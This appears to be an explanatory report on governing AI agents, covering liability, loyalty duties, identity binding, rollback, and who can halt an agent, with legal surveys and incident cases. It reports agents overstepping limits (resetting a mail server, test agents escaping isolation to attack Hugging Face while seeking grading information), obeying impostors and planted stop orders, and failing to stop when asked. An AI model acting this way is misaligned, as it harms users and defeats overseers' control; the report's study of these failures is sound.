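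Regulators can raise the intermediary's share of losses by requiring more capital or banning low liability caps. They can also require insurance, which works if the insurer checks for the safer system and charges less to intermediaries that have it. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the custodian again has no reason to pay the $2 million. Where none of this is practical, a regulator can require the system itself, but it then needs to know which precautions work, and the intermediary usually knows that better.

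Liability is even weaker against disloyalty, because the victim may never notice it. Suppose an agent steers a million users to hotels that cost $20 more than equally good alternatives, and the company behind it earns a $10 commission on each booking. If 10,000 of those users notice and get their $20 back, the company pays $200,000 and keeps $9.8 million. To remove the profit, it would have to pay each of the 10,000 users $1,000.

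### Can an AI agent owe duties?

Under American agency law, a person who acts on behalf of someone else, such as a broker, owes that principal loyalty, care, disclosure of important facts and obedience to lawful instructions. An agent who breaks these duties may have to pay for the harm and hand over any secret profit. Legal scholars disagree about how much these rules help when the agent is software.

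In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million from a $100,000 investment on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back, or whether it may hire other agents. Principals have faced the same questions with human agents. Kolt is less confident in the usual remedies of rewards, monitoring and penalties, which may not work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

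In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about engineering. They use agency law to identify harms, then ask how software can avoid them. An AI agent can act on an outside service only through requests the service accepts, so if a bank rejects transfers above $1,000, the agent can't make a larger one. A human broker could make an unauthorised deal and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls can therefore constrain AI agents more strongly than the law constrains human ones. But they find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to train agents for it.

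*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that AI agents don't fit the legal category of agent. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the app's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The paper also examines the duties a legal agent owes. On loyalty, it cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and the cost of the same coding task can vary by up to 30 times between runs. On care, it describes an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. On obedience, agents miss instructions they should follow and follow some they should refuse.

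Some of these failures will become rarer as models improve, but the problem of enforcement will remain because an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Employers are usually liable for what their employees do at work, but Cheong and colleagues doubt that this rule extends easily to AI agents. Courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job or for personal reasons, and software has no personal reasons.

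The three papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and none would rely on threatening the software with penalties. Desai and Riedl's controls work well for limits that a program can check, such as an amount or a list of payees. They don't show whether the agent chose a supplier because it was the best one or because it paid a commission. To address the agent's reasons, someone has to hold the company responsible, and courts can already do so in simple cases. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held responsible for a price its customer-service software promised and the airline didn't want to honour.

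### A duty of loyalty for companies

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, would put the duty on developers and deployers. They think that existing law is unlikely to impose it, since agency law presupposes a principal who controls what the agent does. This creates an awkward result for Ines, who would have the weakest claim to the law's protection when she had given up the most control. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, with at least four obligations:

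- The company discloses referral fees and other business ties that could influence the agent.
- It doesn't steer users toward its own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests.
- It uses data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- It gets the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

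Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, they argue, because the user doesn't see the options the agent rejected. Their example of a conflict of interest is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether its profit margins and advertising relationships affect the recommendations. The example shows that Amazon has a reason to steer users but doesn't prove that it does.

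The duty would apply only within the task the user delegated, and at first only in fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. That limit partly answers Cheong and colleagues' warning that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user could be dangerous if it ignored safety rules to serve her. For example, a company can owe Ines honest advice about suppliers without being obliged to help her commit fraud.

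The obligation to get consent is the weakest of the four, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. A consent screen may mainly give the company evidence for its defence. The ban on steering is more useful, because it doesn't depend on Ines noticing anything. But somebody has to detect the steering, and Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits won't be enough, for the reason the hotel example shows.

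Congress has not gone far in this direction. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. It would forbid agents from benefiting the company that runs them in ways that harm the user. It would also require NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop ways to verify an agent's identity and permissions, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it would not require companies to adopt them.

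### Identity, incident reports and rollback

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody can tell which company's agent did what. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which means checking a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a person without showing her name publicly. The identity could stay hidden unless, say, a court needed it.

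Agents now usually log in with their users' credentials, so a bank can't tell an agent from its user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the bank to be able to verify who the user is, which company runs the agent, and what the user has authorised. If Ines had allowed payments of up to $500 to three suppliers, the bank could refuse a $900 payment or any payment to a fourth supplier. These checks would also create a record of who exceeded the authority, though the record wouldn't by itself settle who should pay.

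*Incident reporting* addresses harm that the responsible company can't see. If Ines's agent sends a supplier's agent a message with malicious instructions hidden in it, the damage happens on the supplier's side. Chan and colleagues suggest letting other parties, including other agents, report such events. Because companies may hesitate to report their own failures, Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation as a model for learning from mistakes. But confidentiality doesn't help a victim who wants compensation, and the researchers expect accountability to need some government involvement. Agents could also flood the system with convincing false reports.

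Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requiring companies to tell the FTC about unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions, with shorter deadlines for more serious cases. This would cover events such as deleted emails or an expensive hotel booking, which the reporting rules proposed for the most capable models mostly leave out.

A *rollback* voids or undoes what an agent did. Card chargebacks already do this for some payments, and a messaging service could delete a malicious message before other agents read it. Some actions can't be undone, such as physically injuring someone or sending a secret that someone has already read. The organisation that wants a rollback may also be unable to carry it out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a company can control every agent in its own systems, but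 needs shared rules once its agents deal with those of other organisations. On the open internet, there is no central authority to order a rollback.

Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users careless, because someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. They suggest making rollbacks conditional on insurance terms such as a co-payment, and the earlier calculation shows how large it needs to be. Suppose Ines can spend $5 worth of her time checking a purchase, which removes a 2% chance of losing $1,000 and so saves $20 on average. She gains nothing by checking if a rollback returns all her money, but checking becomes worthwhile once she bears more than a quarter of the loss.

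Suppose the provider can also reduce the risk but, as in the custodian's case, finds it worthwhile only if it bears more than two thirds of the loss. A split of 70% to the provider and 30% to Ines then gives both a reason to be careful. If the shares needed to motivate each of them added up to more than 100%, no split would work, and a regulator would have to require one of the precautions directly. Ines cannot prevent a theft from a custodian's own systems, so there is no reason to make her share that loss.

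### New liability rules

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company could still argue that someone else was at fault, and Ines would still have to prove her case, for instance that the company was careless and that this caused her loss. Proving this may be the hardest part, because several companies are involved and they hold the logs.

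The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Cheong and colleagues cite the directive as an example of rules that respond to one side knowing much more than the other. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later software updates, which matters for agents that change after the user has tested them.

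The directive sets no overall cap on liability, and a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the directive. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may pay victims through a compensation scheme, but they don't have to.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, however. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. The manufacturer of an agent that wipes Ines's family photographs could therefore be liable. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when the agent sends $2,000 from her workshop's account to a fraudster. To recover that money, she would have to rely on payment law, negligence or her contract with the app's maker, which may limit her claim to a year's subscription.

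## Who can stop an AI system, and at which point

Compensation comes after the harm. While an agent is still sending Ines's money to the wrong account, she needs somebody to stop it, and the person who notices the problem may not be able to.

*Stop authority* is the recognised right to order that a running system be stopped, which is different from the technical ability to stop it. A night engineer at a cloud company may be able to shut down Ines's agent without having the right to. A judge may have the right but need the engineer to carry out the order.

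### Seven places to halt an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) maps six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them can leave something else running. The table applies this idea to a managed agent such as the one in Ines's bookkeeping app. The times are rough estimates of how long a halt takes after someone decides on it.

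| Where | Who can act | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's session | Ines, if the app has a stop button; the deployer | Seconds | Requests already sent; on some services, work in separate threads |
| The program that runs the agent | Whoever runs its server, here the provider | Seconds to minutes | Requests already sent; a new copy, if someone starts one elsewhere |
| Credentials | The deployer, at the vault; Ines, at her bank | Seconds at the bank; at the vault, not until the platform's next check | The agent, with its other logins and tools |
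| The outside service | The bank or shop | Instant for an automatic block; minutes to days if a person must decide | The agent, at every other service |
| The deployer's account | The provider | Minutes | Anything the deployer runs on its own servers |
| The provider's model | The provider, sometimes on a government's order | Minutes to hours | The agent's program, which may switch to another model |
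| The cloud machines | The cloud company or data centre | Seconds to minutes, after finding the right machines | Copies on other machines |

None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done, a limit Perez calls the "blind spot of stop". The messages it has sent, the orders it has placed, the payments it has made and the records it has changed all remain.

A narrow halt may also leave the agent another route. If Ines cancels its bank login, the agent may retry or pay with a card the merchant has on file. A broad halt, such as suspending the deployer's account, closes more routes but affects people who have done nothing wrong. Cutting a machine's power can even destroy the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

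The best first step therefore depends on the fault. If the agent has misunderstood Ines, she should stop the session. If a thief may have copied the bank login, she should cancel the login first, because it will still work after the agent has stopped.

Halting an agent halfway through a task can itself cause problems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.), an early OpenAI white paper, gives the example of a user who shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has invited only two. The paper suggests that the agent prepare for this before it starts, for instance with a script that would warn the two guests that the meeting may not happen. It also says the user should be able to shut down any agents the first one has started.

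If the user can't or won't stop an agent that is doing harm, Shavit and colleagues suggest two backups, the deployer and the data centre operator. But the operator can't halt the right agent unless it knows roughly what its customers are running, and many customers would rather keep that private.

### What a delay costs

Suppose Ines's agent takes four actions a minute and has started paying the wrong people. If the app has no stop button and the support desk takes 15 minutes to act on her request, the agent completes 60 more actions. With a button that works in 10 seconds, it completes about 0.7 on average. If one action in 20 is a payment she can't reverse, the agent makes an average of three such payments during the support desk's delay, compared with 0.03 during the button's.

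The agent also acts before anyone notices the problem. If Ines takes 20 minutes to spot the first wrong payment, the agent has already taken 80 actions. By the time it stops, the total is 140 if she uses the support desk and about 81 if she uses the button. The button is 90 times faster than the desk, but it cuts the total by only about two fifths. An alert that reached her within a minute of the first payment to a new account would cut the total by at least as much.

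Delay does far more harm when one fault affects everyone. If an update to the bookkeeping app causes the same mistake for 500 customers, their agents together take 30,000 actions in 15 minutes. The support desk will probably need longer than that, since all 500 customers will be calling it. A deployer that can pause every session within a minute limits the total to 2,000 actions, just as an emergency pause limits a theft from a blockchain bridge.

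### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that lawmakers focus too much on the stop button and too little on the arrangements around it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

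Perez asks four questions about any such arrangement:

1. What can be stopped, at which point, and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it?
3. What evidence justifies a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people decide whether the evidence is good enough?

An escalator is a simple case because stopping it stops the whole machine, anyone present may do so, the danger is easy to see, and no expertise is needed.

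It is harder to say who can stop Ines's agent, and when. She can stop the session only if the deployer has given her a button, and she can't stop a payment the bank has already made. One strange payee is reason enough for her to halt her own agent, but the deployer would want more evidence before cutting off 500 customers. The first person to notice an error may be the timber merchant whose money hasn't arrived or a stranger who has received it by mistake, and neither of them can halt anything.

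The questions also help distinguish failures that look alike. Summer Yue had the right to stop the agent that was deleting her email and knew what was wrong, but she had no working control on her phone. In a case Perez invented, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The company that runs the agent could turn the oven off but doesn't know about the fire. Perez would require makers of such equipment to fit a manual control that anyone present can use without logging in.

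That works for ovens, which have people nearby, but not for bank accounts. A railway may be a better model, because passengers who see danger can raise an alarm without controlling the brakes. Drivers and controllers then check the alarm and coordinate the stop with the trains behind.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the remaining 1,400 and record what had stopped the system or could have. Where the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

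In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did within a day in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

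Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 involved one that was available but that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez distinguishes missing authority, where the means existed but nobody had the legal power to use them or to make someone else do so, from missing technology:

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
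| All 632 | 506 (80%) | 126 (20%) |
| Systems with little autonomy | 467 (87%) | 71 (13%) |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 (58%) | 25 (42%) |
| Agents | 5 (14%) | 30 (86%) |

For most AI systems the gap seems to be legal, while for agents it seems to be technical. The gap is also mostly technical for physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. But the evidence on agents is thin. Of the 30 technical gaps in the bottom row, 23 involve vehicles or robots, and only 6 involve software agents like the one that pays Ines's bills.

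A database of things that went wrong will contain few of the stops that prevented harm, so it cannot show that people fail to stop 80% of dangerous AI systems. Some harms are also over too quickly for anyone to interrupt. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop, because the collision was already over.

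The split between authority and technology is less certain than the 80% figure. In about 80% of the incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed their answer in 5.

The claim that the law is the main obstacle depends even more on how one classifies harm from AI-generated content that spreads across platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez treats this harm as a gap in authority, reasoning that victims mainly lack a legal right to have the content removed. Both models' outputs cite this coding rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

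### The June withdrawal

The database version that Perez used predates two of the most instructive cases. The first began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Automatic filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

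Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to a headline from the news site Axios that Perez cites. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it never published the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company then trained a new filter that blocked the method.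 Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government had, or at least claimed, the authority to order a halt, but it could not shut the system off itself. Anthropic could, but the only halt it could carry out in time applied to everyone, so Americans lost a service that the order let them keep. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the halt would have been narrower, but every user would have had to prove who they were.

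Users had no part in this. If Ines's bookkeeping app had run on Fable 5, she wouldn't have known the order was coming, and she would have had no obvious way to challenge it, since it was unpublished and addressed to another company. Her agent would have stopped until the deployer moved it to another model. Even if she had a working stop button, it wouldn't have let her keep the agent running.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

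In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up without permission. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the program grading their test worked.

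Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

The victim did all of this as an outside service, one of the rows in the table above. It didn't need permission to defend its own systems, and its own records gave it enough evidence to act. But it could only block the agents from those systems, which left them running and able to try another company. Only OpenAI and whoever ran its machines could have stopped the agents from running. An agent taking four actions a minute would complete about 23,000 in four days.

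Hugging Face has a security team, but a less capable victim would have had no way to stop the agents. Ines's timber merchant, for example, has only a laptop and a part-time bookkeeper. If unknown agents got into his accounts, he could change his passwords and call the police, but he wouldn't know which company to ask to halt them.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want to solve that problem with a version of the identity binding that Chan and colleagues proposed. An independent registry would link each agent to a responsible person or company, and a victim could ask the registry to trace the agent. A bank might demand an agent's identifier before a large transfer, while a shop selling screws might not. The registry would also have to track agents that split into copies or merge.

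This probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't expect its test agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to register them. Websites could turn away unregistered agents, but only if they could tell an agent from a person. And although an identifier shows which company to contact, it doesn't oblige that company to respond in the middle of the night. Identifiers would be most useful for ordinary mistakes by ordinary agents, such as a payment sent to the wrong merchant.

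### What the law requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), deployers must suspend their use of a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

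Neither rule applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act to delay them. The new timetable covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include both articles, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies would follow.

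The rules will also apply only to high-risk systems. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. An agent that pays a workshop's invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require it to have a stop button.

The Act counts anyone who uses a system in their work as a deployer, so an employer with CV-sorting software could halt it or assign someone to do so, but the applicants couldn't. They may ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, and they may complain to a public authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The employer can suspend only her own use, so if she discovers that the software rejects everyone over fifty, she can't stop other employers from using it.

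National authorities can take a dangerous system off the market, but Perez notes that the Act doesn't let them press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that chatbots and agents are built on. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore has an explicit legal basis for the kind of order that the United States improvised in June.

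The US has no equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate steps of this kind, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill allows a request for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It does not specify when service may resume.

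The bill, which Congress hadn't passed by October 2026, would have done little for the victim in July. It applies to incidents that have already happened, and it gives the Secretary the power to order a stop. Neither a user nor a company under attack could invoke it.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law target systems in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall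 a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to do so. California's much narrower rule requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee removes the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

The count of seven leaves out measures that affect a single user. That makes sense for a study of dangerous systems, but it excludes the rule that matters most to someone like Ines. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services, such as companion chatbots, require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the system keeps running for everyone else. Twelve American states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the operator to end a conversation.

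### What companies promise, and to whom

The leading developers' safety policies mostly concern models that aren't yet in use, and none of the three policies discussed here provides for halting a model that people are already using. According to Perez, Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development and release in some circumstances, Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a release, and OpenAI's provides for halting further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, but continued to develop the model.

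These companies sell products that users can stop, such as Anthropic's managed service, but a developer can later redesign that feature. Shavit and colleagues go further in OpenAI's white paper and suggest requiring deployers to ensure that a user can always shut down an agent. This is a proposal for discussion rather than a commitment by OpenAI.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires that the people responsible for overseeing a system be able to understand when and how to interrupt it. According to Perez, developers must also state how long a rollback or a feature shutoff takes to reach every place where the system runs. Few other documents require this figure, which determines how many more actions an agent can complete before it stops.

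In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, argued in October that businesses should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. The Next Web reports that he thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

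Who can stop an agent depends on who counts as "authorised". Nadella's comparison suggests someone the business has put in charge, because a company's managers can suspend an employee's access and its customers can't. If Ines runs an agent directly for her own workshop, she is the business and can authorise herself. But if she uses the bookkeeping app, the authorised person may be an engineer at the app's maker, and she would again have to wait 15 minutes for the support desk. The draft code's requirement that models accept shutdown doesn't settle who can order it, since a model could accept every valid order to stop even if Ines couldn't give one.

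An app maker that wanted to include her could promise a button that ends her session within ten seconds, whatever the model is doing. The app maker couldn't safely give the same button to the timber merchant, who might use it to delay her payments to his competitors. But it could give him an address for reporting a wrong payment, and promise that someone with the power to halt the agent will answer within a fixed time.

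## When the power to stop should itself be limited

The timber merchant might misuse a stop button, but honest people can also do harm by stopping a system too abruptly or at the wrong moment. And if a system rarely fails, most of the stops people order will be mistakes. So it is reasonable to ask whether a sufficiently reliable system should have a stop button at all.

### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

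An escalator's emergency button stops it immediately, so pressing it needlessly can injure riders. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicize its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London instead fines people who stop an escalator without an emergency. Both cities still let anyone press the button, since a trapped rider can't wait for an expert.

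At a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, because the running process controls heat and pressure. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit orders it. Trained operators can still make mistakes. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed a series of alarms on a familiar problem, and a gas release killed four workers.

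Stopping a train requires coordination, because the train behind may run into it. On current carriages, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can leave safely. But passengers need to know that someone has received the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

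Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who set off a warning charge on the rail had to assume danger if no further signal followed. Similarly, an agent that loses contact with the server that could stop it should probably assume danger and pause.

### What a safe halt means for an agent

Ines might stop her agent halfway through a payment, or halfway through a *data migration*, such as moving her customer records from an old bookkeeping system to a new one. What should happen next depends on the exact moment:

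| When she stops it | What a safe halt requires |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the payment | Drop the payment and list it as unpaid |
| The bank has the request but hasn't confirmed it | Ask the bank what happened, and don't send it again |
| The agent has paid a deposit but not the balance | Hold the balance and tell Ines when it is due |
| The agent is copying records | Stop at once and keep using the old system |
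| The agent is switching to the new system | Finish the switch or undo it, so that new invoices all go to one place |
| The agent is deleting the old records | Stop at once, because they are the backup |

The developer has to decide this in advance, because nobody can work it out in the seconds after pressing a button. A separate program can then query the bank or undo the switch, so the agent doesn't have to keep working.

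Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. An agent could have both kinds of stop. An orderly stop would give it 30 seconds to finish or undo the current step, and an immediate stop would follow when the time ran out. An agent that takes four actions a minute could take two more in that time. The program that runs the agent should enforce the limit, because an agent that decides when it has finished may always find something left to do.

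An orderly stop can also work for many machines at once. When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air land. It lifted the ban only after specifying the repairs each plane needed before flying again. A deployer halting 500 customers' agents could let each agent reach a safe point, then keep them all off until it had fixed the fault.

A halted system can still be dangerous if nobody secures it. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, so nothing kept the air brakes pressurized. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A halted agent can similarly leave behind scheduled payments, open logins and instructions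 to other agents, and someone has to deal with each of them.

### When automation overrules pilots

Many airliners have *flight envelope protection*, software that keeps the plane within safe limits, for example by preventing a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift. Perez cites the safety researchers Dekker and Woods, who write that this software has the authority to take control from the crew. Aviation is therefore a test case for whether reliable automation should overrule trained people.

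The best-documented failure of this kind is Qantas flight 72, which *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three data units began sending false readings, including for the angle at which air met the wings. The flight computers compared the three units, and if one reading jumped, they relied on a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This filter worked well, but it failed when false readings came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers responded to the false data by pushing the nose down.

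The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, so it is weak evidence that the software did more harm than good. A fair comparison would also count the accidents the software prevented. A stop button would not have prevented the first dive, because no pilot could have reacted in time. The crew's authority mattered afterwards, when they judged that the plane might dive again and decided to land.

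People also fail to use the stops they have. If a plane comes in to land too fast or too high, the rules may require the pilot to abandon the landing and try again, which is called a go-around. According to Perez, a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project found that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other planes still land safely, but the industry has responded to the low rate of go-arounds with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

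Neither example supports taking away people's power to stop a system. Flight envelope protection limits the crew's power to act by blocking a few extreme manoeuvres while they keep flying the plane. The go-around figure is a reason to add automatic warnings or stops for when people hesitate. An agent's provider could follow both examples by refusing payments above a fixed limit and pausing the agent when something looks wrong, while still letting Ines stop it whenever she likes.

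### Orders from impostors

An agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already refused this person, it detected that the account number was the same and refused again.

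In a new private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor's name as proof of identity. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues write in one place that it also complied with an order to shut down, and in another that it began preparing to shut down.

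Another researcher halted the same agent without impersonating anyone. The agent had published the names of six researchers, including this one, without their consent, and the researcher complained and rejected every remedy it offered. Eventually the agent agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users, until its owner told it to stay. During the argument, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering because it had no way to block messages, so even when an agent agrees to stop, the program that runs it has to carry out the stop.

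*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in seven models on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The researchers either sent a stop request directly as plain text or planted it in a file or database result that the agent read while working, where it should have had no authority.

| Model | Didn't stop when asked directly | Stopped for a planted request |
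|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that obeyed most readily were generally also the easiest to fool. But the middle column isn't simply an error rate, because the models couldn't check who had sent the request, and a model that ignores an unsigned order may just be cautious.

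### What an identity check is worth

In the main experiment, Biyani and colleagues named a trusted operator in the instructions and let the model ask the program running it to verify the operator's digital signature on an order to stop. On the same tasks, Fable 5's failures to stop fell from 23.0% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%. DeepSeek was the exception, at 8.5% with the check and 6.7% without. The researchers didn't repeat the planted requests with signatures, so the experiment doesn't show how many forged orders the check would catch.

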